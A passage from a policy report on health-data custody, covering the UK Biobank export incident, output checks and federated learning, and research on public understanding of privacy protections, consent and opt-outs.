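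These are reasonable objections to calling the work forensic. The committee's membership supports them too, since all five members already served on UK Biobank's committees and one chaired the committee that approves access. It did have an outside risk expert, whom it doesn't name, and it reported unflattering facts about UK Biobank. It published the figure of 700 institutions and attributed the accidental postings to the old download policy. But it produced its findings in about six weeks, without the full logs, so they are better evidence of how the export was possible than of everything the sellers did.

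### What an output check can catch

To keep records inside a secure data environment, a custodian can send each outgoing file to a holding area, often called an airlock, where a person or program checks it for individual records and small counts before releasing it. NHS England's environment has such a service.

UK Biobank follows the "Five Safes", a widely used framework for access to sensitive data. One of the five is safe outputs. medConfidential points out that the official definition requires someone to screen the outputs, while UK Biobank's version was to review researchers' publications. That review can't catch a file that a researcher downloads and never publishes.

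In April, Collins proposed a strict limit on file sizes as a first step, but that would have been a poor substitute for checking the contents. medConfidential puts the full set of tables at about 20 gigabytes, but ten facts about each of 500,000 volunteers, at four bytes per fact, take up only 20 megabytes. Legitimate results covering millions of genetic variants can be far larger.

UK Biobank estimated that checking the contents of files manually would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it wants an AI system to sort them. The system would have to recognise records that a researcher has disguised as something else, and nobody has yet shown how well it can do this.

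Trained models are even harder to check. A checker can see that a table has one row per volunteer, but can't read a model's parameters in the same way. The committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. UK Biobank's policy forbids researchers to pass on a model that can do this, so somebody has to test each model before it leaves.

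medConfidential proposes a simpler rule, under which findings can leave an environment but large models cannot. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which found that the drug dexamethasone helped certain Covid patients. Doctors could read that result, question it and act on it without running any software. The rule would protect patients well, but a model that predicts heart failure is useful only if a hospital can run it. The environment would then have to supply predictions to hospitals, which is a much bigger job than supporting research. The rule would also be a problem for federated learning, whose usual product is a trained model.

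### The slow reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and told researchers to expect it back in early May. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) later proposed readmitting researchers in stages from September. At first they could analyse data but not download results. Manual checks with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and automated ones by early 2027. UK Biobank extended all projects by six months to make up for the disruption.

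UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for the plan. Outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, the bodies that supply health records must agree, and each institution must have met its obligations, including deletion. The last condition gives UK Biobank some leverage over the 700 institutions that haven't confirmed deletion, at least those that want to keep using its data.

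The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met the requirements, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health records. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 November, described the same situation. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, describes the dataset as "reopening" in stages.

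### What would have prevented each failure

The Foresight data stayed where they were supposed to, but people disagreed about whether the purpose was allowed. The UK Biobank data left, even though the projects had approved purposes. A measure that addresses one of these problems may not address the other.

| Measure | Foresight | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Federation | Would have given GP practices a chance to refuse, but not settled what counts as Covid research | Would have ruled out routine downloads, but not records disguised as results |
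| Output checks | No effect, because nothing had left | Would probably have stopped the exports from the platform, but not recovered older downloads |
| Differential privacy | No effect on the purpose | No effect on someone copying the records themselves |
| Lineage | Could have raised the question before training | Helped to trace the data afterwards |

If each GP practice had kept its records and trained Foresight locally, the researchers would have needed thousands of practices to take part, so the doctors' bodies would very likely have known about the project before it was announced. But a practice can only refuse a request if somebody there reads it. If the software had accepted every job automatically, the practices might have known no more than they did in 2025. Software can also override a refusal, as IQVIA's did when it extracted records from pharmacies that had declined to supply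 them.

UK Biobank's platform already had one important feature of a federation, since researchers sent their programs to the data and received results. A federated site also has to release its model update. An update with a million parameters has room for two facts about each of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers. If a site runs whatever code it receives, a dishonest researcher could fill the update with records instead of training results. The site would have to check both the program before running it and the update it produces. Secure aggregation could make it harder for the server to check updates, because it hides each site's update.

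Lineage helped UK Biobank trace data that had been offered for sale. Each project receives its own codes for the volunteers, so staff could match the codes in a seller's screenshot to a particular hospital's project. This let UK Biobank ban the right institutions within days, and the prospect of being traced may deter some researchers. Lineage couldn't stop the export, however, and the Beijing case shows that a trace can lead to two projects at once.

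For Foresight, a "Covid-19 only" label on the GP data would have passed to the model. But HDR UK's board would presumably have judged that the project matched the label, since the board had already approved it as Covid research. The label would have helped only if it had also triggered a review by somebody outside HDR UK. NHS England already had independent advisers for such reviews, but Foresight didn't go through them.

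None of the four measures deals with borrowed credentials. UK Biobank has added multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. That stops a thief who has only a password, but a researcher willing to lend a colleague the password can share the code too.

Neither case shows how often promises are broken. People outside the custodian raised the alarm both times, after a press release for Foresight and an anonymous email for UK Biobank. The committee's risk expert thought that UK Biobank might never have noticed the listings without that email, since its own monitoring had missed them. The count of three listings, against more than 4,000 projects that received downloads, leaves out any copies that people passed on privately. The Foresight case also doesn't show how many other projects used Covid data too broadly. medConfidential counts more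 than 100 projects that HDR UK approved by the same route, but accepts that some were ordinary Covid research.

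## What contributors understand and expect

When the health secretary issued a new Direction in 2026 on reusing England's pandemic GP data, medConfidential (2026) wrote that it "breaks the promises Government made when data was collected". The change may be lawful, but a patient who remembers hearing "Covid only" may still feel that the government broke its word. To avoid that, a custodian needs to know what contributors think it promised. In surveys and experiments, many people assume limits nobody promised them, and they often misunderstand the technical protections.

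### What people hear in "differential privacy"

*I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) surveyed 2,424 Americans online. Some imagined their doctor asking them to share their medical records with a research non-profit, and others imagined a friend asking for their salary for a pay-transparency project.

Before deciding, 60% of respondents in the first of two surveys wanted to know more about the risk of their data reaching other organisations, and 52% about the risk of hacking. Only 41% wanted to know whether published charts could reveal their information, although this is the only listed leak that every form of differential privacy limits.

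The second survey tested six short descriptions, based on 76 that companies, journalists and academics had published. One told people that they "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". People who read it had 2.6 times the odds of believing that hackers could not learn their information, compared with people who read no description. That belief would have been wrong for a system like the 2020 US census, which held exact answers and added noise only to published figures.

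None of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to share. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the descriptions often didn't address the reader's own worry. Someone concerned about other organisations, for example, might read a text that mainly eased fears of hacking. An earlier study by Xiong and colleagues found that people were more willing to share, but it used longer descriptions and excluded people who failed a comprehension test twice, whereas patients reading a leaflet aren't tested.

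### Explaining epsilon as odds

People can make sense of epsilon if someone translates it. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, asked 963 Americans to imagine a staff survey about a manager who might retaliate against critics. The manager knows that everyone else will answer favourably, and receives a count of complaints with noise added. Some respondents saw figures like these for one value of epsilon:

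| Epsilon | Reports out of 100 that would make the manager suspect you, if you stay out | If you take part and complain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

People who saw the odds understood the risk better than those who saw five example reports for each choice. Respondents also became less willing to share as epsilon rose. The estimated odds of sharing at an epsilon of 4 were less than half those at 0.1.

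However, the people who saw the example reports were the most willing to share, and they understood the risk worst. Their odds of sharing were about three times those of people with no privacy protection, compared with about twice for people who read the risk stated as odds in text. A company that chose its explanation by counting sign-ups would therefore choose the example reports.

People may be harder to persuade to share medical records. In *Models Matter* (2024), respondents were somewhat more willing to share them when noise was added before the data reached the collector, but none of the explanations tested had a significant effect. Many reluctant respondents said the information was too private, while other respondents wanted to help people whatever the protection.

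### Explaining federated learning

Xian, Lee-Kan and colleagues, in *User-Centric Textual Descriptions of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Ad Tracking and Analytics*, tested descriptions of several methods on 306 Americans. About 60 of them read about federated learning without added noise. They read that a social media platform would never receive their exact behavioural data, only a model of their interests, which it would merge with other people's models. About half of this group still thought that the platform collected and combined everyone's data. One wrote that "your data is pooled with other users so that everyone remains anonymous".

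The typical reader got two of five true-or-false questions right, which is no better than guessing. But Xian and colleagues marked harshly, counting "false" as the correct answer to all five, even for the statement that data the platform shared with partners could reveal a person's behaviour. Attackers have recovered records from updates and training text from finished models, so some of the sceptics marked wrong had some reason to answer "true".

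If Hospital A told its patients that their records would never leave the building, some would still picture a central database, and others might conclude that nothing about them could leak. Telling them what the model is for would probably help more. In *Comprehension from Chaos*, Kacsmar, Duddu and colleagues (2022) studied attitudes to private computation, in which organisations analyse their combined data without showing each other the inputs. The protection made people more accepting, but the purpose of the analysis mattered most.

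### Promises that nobody made

In *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, Wang, De Viti and colleagues (2026) asked 494 Americans whether they would donate their medical record to help develop a treatment for a disease such as cancer or stroke. Most read one promise about privacy, and 40 read none. Among those 40, 16 of the 21 people asked by a non-profit thought the non-profit was unlikely to use their records "for another purpose without my consent", while 7 of the 19 asked by a company thought the same of the company.

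Those groups are tiny, but the same belief stood out in the full sample. People who expected the recipient to stick to its purpose had about five times the odds of being willing to donate to a non-profit, and about three times the odds for a company. No other privacy expectation, including anonymity and deletion, was as strongly linked to willingness. The belief may not be what makes people willing to donate, because someone who trusts an organisation may both expect it to behave well and want to help it. Showing people a promise to restrict the purpose made no significant difference to their willingness.

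The finding should still worry charities that rely on broad permission. People who signed UK Biobank's consent form but assumed a narrower purpose could feel betrayed by a use that the form plainly allows.

### Who uses the data, and how the question is put

Public surveys show both strong support for using health data and strong reservations, depending on the question. According to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a survey of 1,279 people in May 2026, 89% were comfortable with the use of their own data. That figure includes 49% who said it depended on the situation, so only about 40% were comfortable without conditions.

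Two German results look even further apart. *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* cites a finding that 79% would share anonymised data for research. In *Health data sharing in Germany*, only 43% would share their data with public research institutions.

| What people were considering | Country | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing anonymised data for research | Germany | 79% |
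| Sharing with public research institutions | Germany | 43% |
| Sharing with private research institutions | Germany | 29% |
| Use of their own data, including "it depends" | UK | 89% |
| Use of their own data, without "it depends" | UK | About 40% |
| Use of patient data to develop AI and digital tools | UK | 35% |

The question that got 79% mentioned anonymity, while the one that got 43% named a recipient. This difference in wording may not explain the whole gap, because the figures come from different surveys. The drop from 43% to 29% is firmer evidence that the recipient affects willingness to share, because the same people answered both questions and only the recipient changed. Germans were least willing to share with technology companies, with 66% unwilling.

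People can also give conflicting answers within one survey. In *Self-monitoring of health*, a study of 21 health device users, 20 said that their willingness to share depended on the research purpose, yet six said they would share unconditionally, so at least five said both.

AI makes some people more reluctant to share their data. *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* (Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson et al., 2025) cites a government survey in which 20% to 40% of the public were sceptical about AI in health research. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* describes eight UK focus groups that help explain this reluctance. Participants doubted that anonymisation would work for rare conditions and preferred sharing data for a specific purpose to building large collections. They distrusted companies but would accept their involvement if patients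 clearly benefited.

### Why so few people opt out

Patients in England can tell the NHS not to use their confidential information for research and planning. By 31 May 2026, 5.62% had used this national opt-out. In the UK tracker, 36% of people didn't know they could opt out and another 21% were unsure, so the remaining 94% of patients did not necessarily approve.

Twenty-seven percent thought they had already opted out. If the national opt-out rate is roughly right for this sample, about four in five of them have not, and the NHS may be using their data in ways they believe they have refused. The comparison is imperfect because the tracker covers the whole UK and some people may have used a separate opt-out at their GP surgery.

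Opting out also takes some effort. NHS Kent and Medway describes two opt-outs, one that stops a GP surgery from sharing data and one that covers the NHS across England. Patients have to ask their GP for the first. They can register the second through the NHS App or by phone, email or post, according to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*.

The events of 2021 suggest that many people who don't opt out of sharing their health records have never considered whether to. The government announced a plan to collect GP records from across England for research and planning, and campaigners publicised the deadline for opting out. More than a million people used the national opt-out in June alone, and the government postponed the plan. Many of them had probably just learned that they had a choice, since it is unlikely that so many people turned against medical research in a month.

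News about a breach doesn't always have that effect. The UK tracker's fieldwork took place about three weeks after the government announced the UK Biobank listings. Of the 31% who remembered news about UK Biobank, 29% said it made them more likely to opt out of NHS data use or stay opted out, and 32% said it did not. However, 43% said the news had made them more supportive of using patient data. Interviewers hadn't shown them a particular story, so some may have been thinking of a medical discovery. Rocher and Morley (2026) argue in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* that leaks undermine trust and willingness to share. The tracker offers only limited support for this, although confidence in data security fell from 58% in July 2025 to 52%.

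These answers are about intentions, and about NHS records rather than UK Biobank's. Withdrawals from UK Biobank would be a more direct measure, but they could easily understate objections, because UK Biobank is still seeking contact details for all its participants and volunteers who haven't heard about the listings can't withdraw over them.

News about Palantir, the US company that supplies the NHS's Federated Data Platform, had a clearer effect. Of those who remembered it, 41% said it made them more likely to opt out, compared with 29% who said it did not. But the national opt-out doesn't apply to that platform. In a reply on Parallel Parliament's *Introduce an NHS data opt-out & require a consultation for system expansions*, the government explains that the platform's uses support direct care, are legally required or involve anonymised data. Someone who opts out because of Palantir may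 therefore wrongly believe that the platform no longer uses their data.

Researchers sometimes fear that publicising the choice to opt out would ruin their data. medConfidential recalls that England's cancer registry predicted the national opt-out would destroy its dataset, which did not happen. The group campaigns for patient choice, so it has an interest in playing down the harm to the data, and there could still be gaps for particular places or groups even if the average opt-out rate is low. But a custodian that relies on people not knowing their options can't use a low opt-out rate as evidence of consent.

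### Broad, narrow or changeable consent

Supporters of broad consent argue that most contributors want their data to do as much good as possible, and that narrow terms frustrate that wish. The evidence partly supports this view. Many respondents gave helping others as their reason for sharing. In a small pilot study, Wang and colleagues found that willingness to share did not differ significantly between diseases, so a patient who would help heart research might well help dementia research too.

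The case for narrow purposes rests on how sharply support falls when the user changes, which most surveys show for companies. That drop supports restricting who uses the data and for what kind of gain more than it supports confining research to one disease. These results suggest that Hospital B's ban on commercial use protects something many patients care about, while Hospital A's limit to heart research may be stricter than most would ask for. A consent form could allow research on any disease and still rule out insurance pricing or require a new decision before a sale.

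One German result seems to conflict with this, since 57% would share their data with health insurers for medical research, more than with public research institutions. But most Germans belong to non-profit statutory health funds, which already handle their medical bills. Agreeing to research by such a fund is very different from letting a life insurer use a model to set premiums.

Dynamic consent would let contributors choose among uses of their data and change their minds later, usually online. In *Patient trust and readiness for digital health-enabled precision care after heart transplantation*, 68% of 93 patients wanted to choose which data to share and with whom, and 74% felt safer if they could revoke consent at any time. But only 30% always read privacy policies, so many might not keep up with frequent consent requests. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular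 artificial intelligence*, some heart patients saw no need for separate consent to AI, while others wanted to be asked every time.

Dynamic consent could work well for letting patients decide which future training runs may use their records. It gives them less control over a model that the hospitals have already published, and patients who feel safer because they can revoke consent need to know about this limit before they agree.

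### Whether a popular use is a rightful one

Suppose 80% of Hospital A's patients would happily contribute their data to dementia research. The hospital promised all its patients that it would use their data only for heart research, and the 80% can't release it from its promise to the rest. Support in a survey of the general public is an even weaker reason to set the promise aside, because most respondents never contributed any data. Their answers may also be a poor guide to what patients want, since *Sharing health data for research purposes* notes that patients are often more willing to share than the public.

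Public deliberation can address some problems with surveys because it gives people time to learn about a subject and discuss it. NHS England and the health department commissioned such a programme in 2024, and NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025) presents the public's recommendations on opt-outs. Better-informed participants may give better advice on future rules, but they can't waive a promise made to someone else.

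Low expectations also cannot excuse a custodian. In Wang and colleagues' survey, people expected less restraint from companies than from non-profits. If expectations alone decided which uses were rightful, a company could gain more freedom to reuse data by becoming less trusted.

Surveys are more useful when the promise is unclear. If most of Hospital B's patients understood "no commercial use" to forbid selling a model, the hospital would struggle to defend a narrower reading of words it chose.
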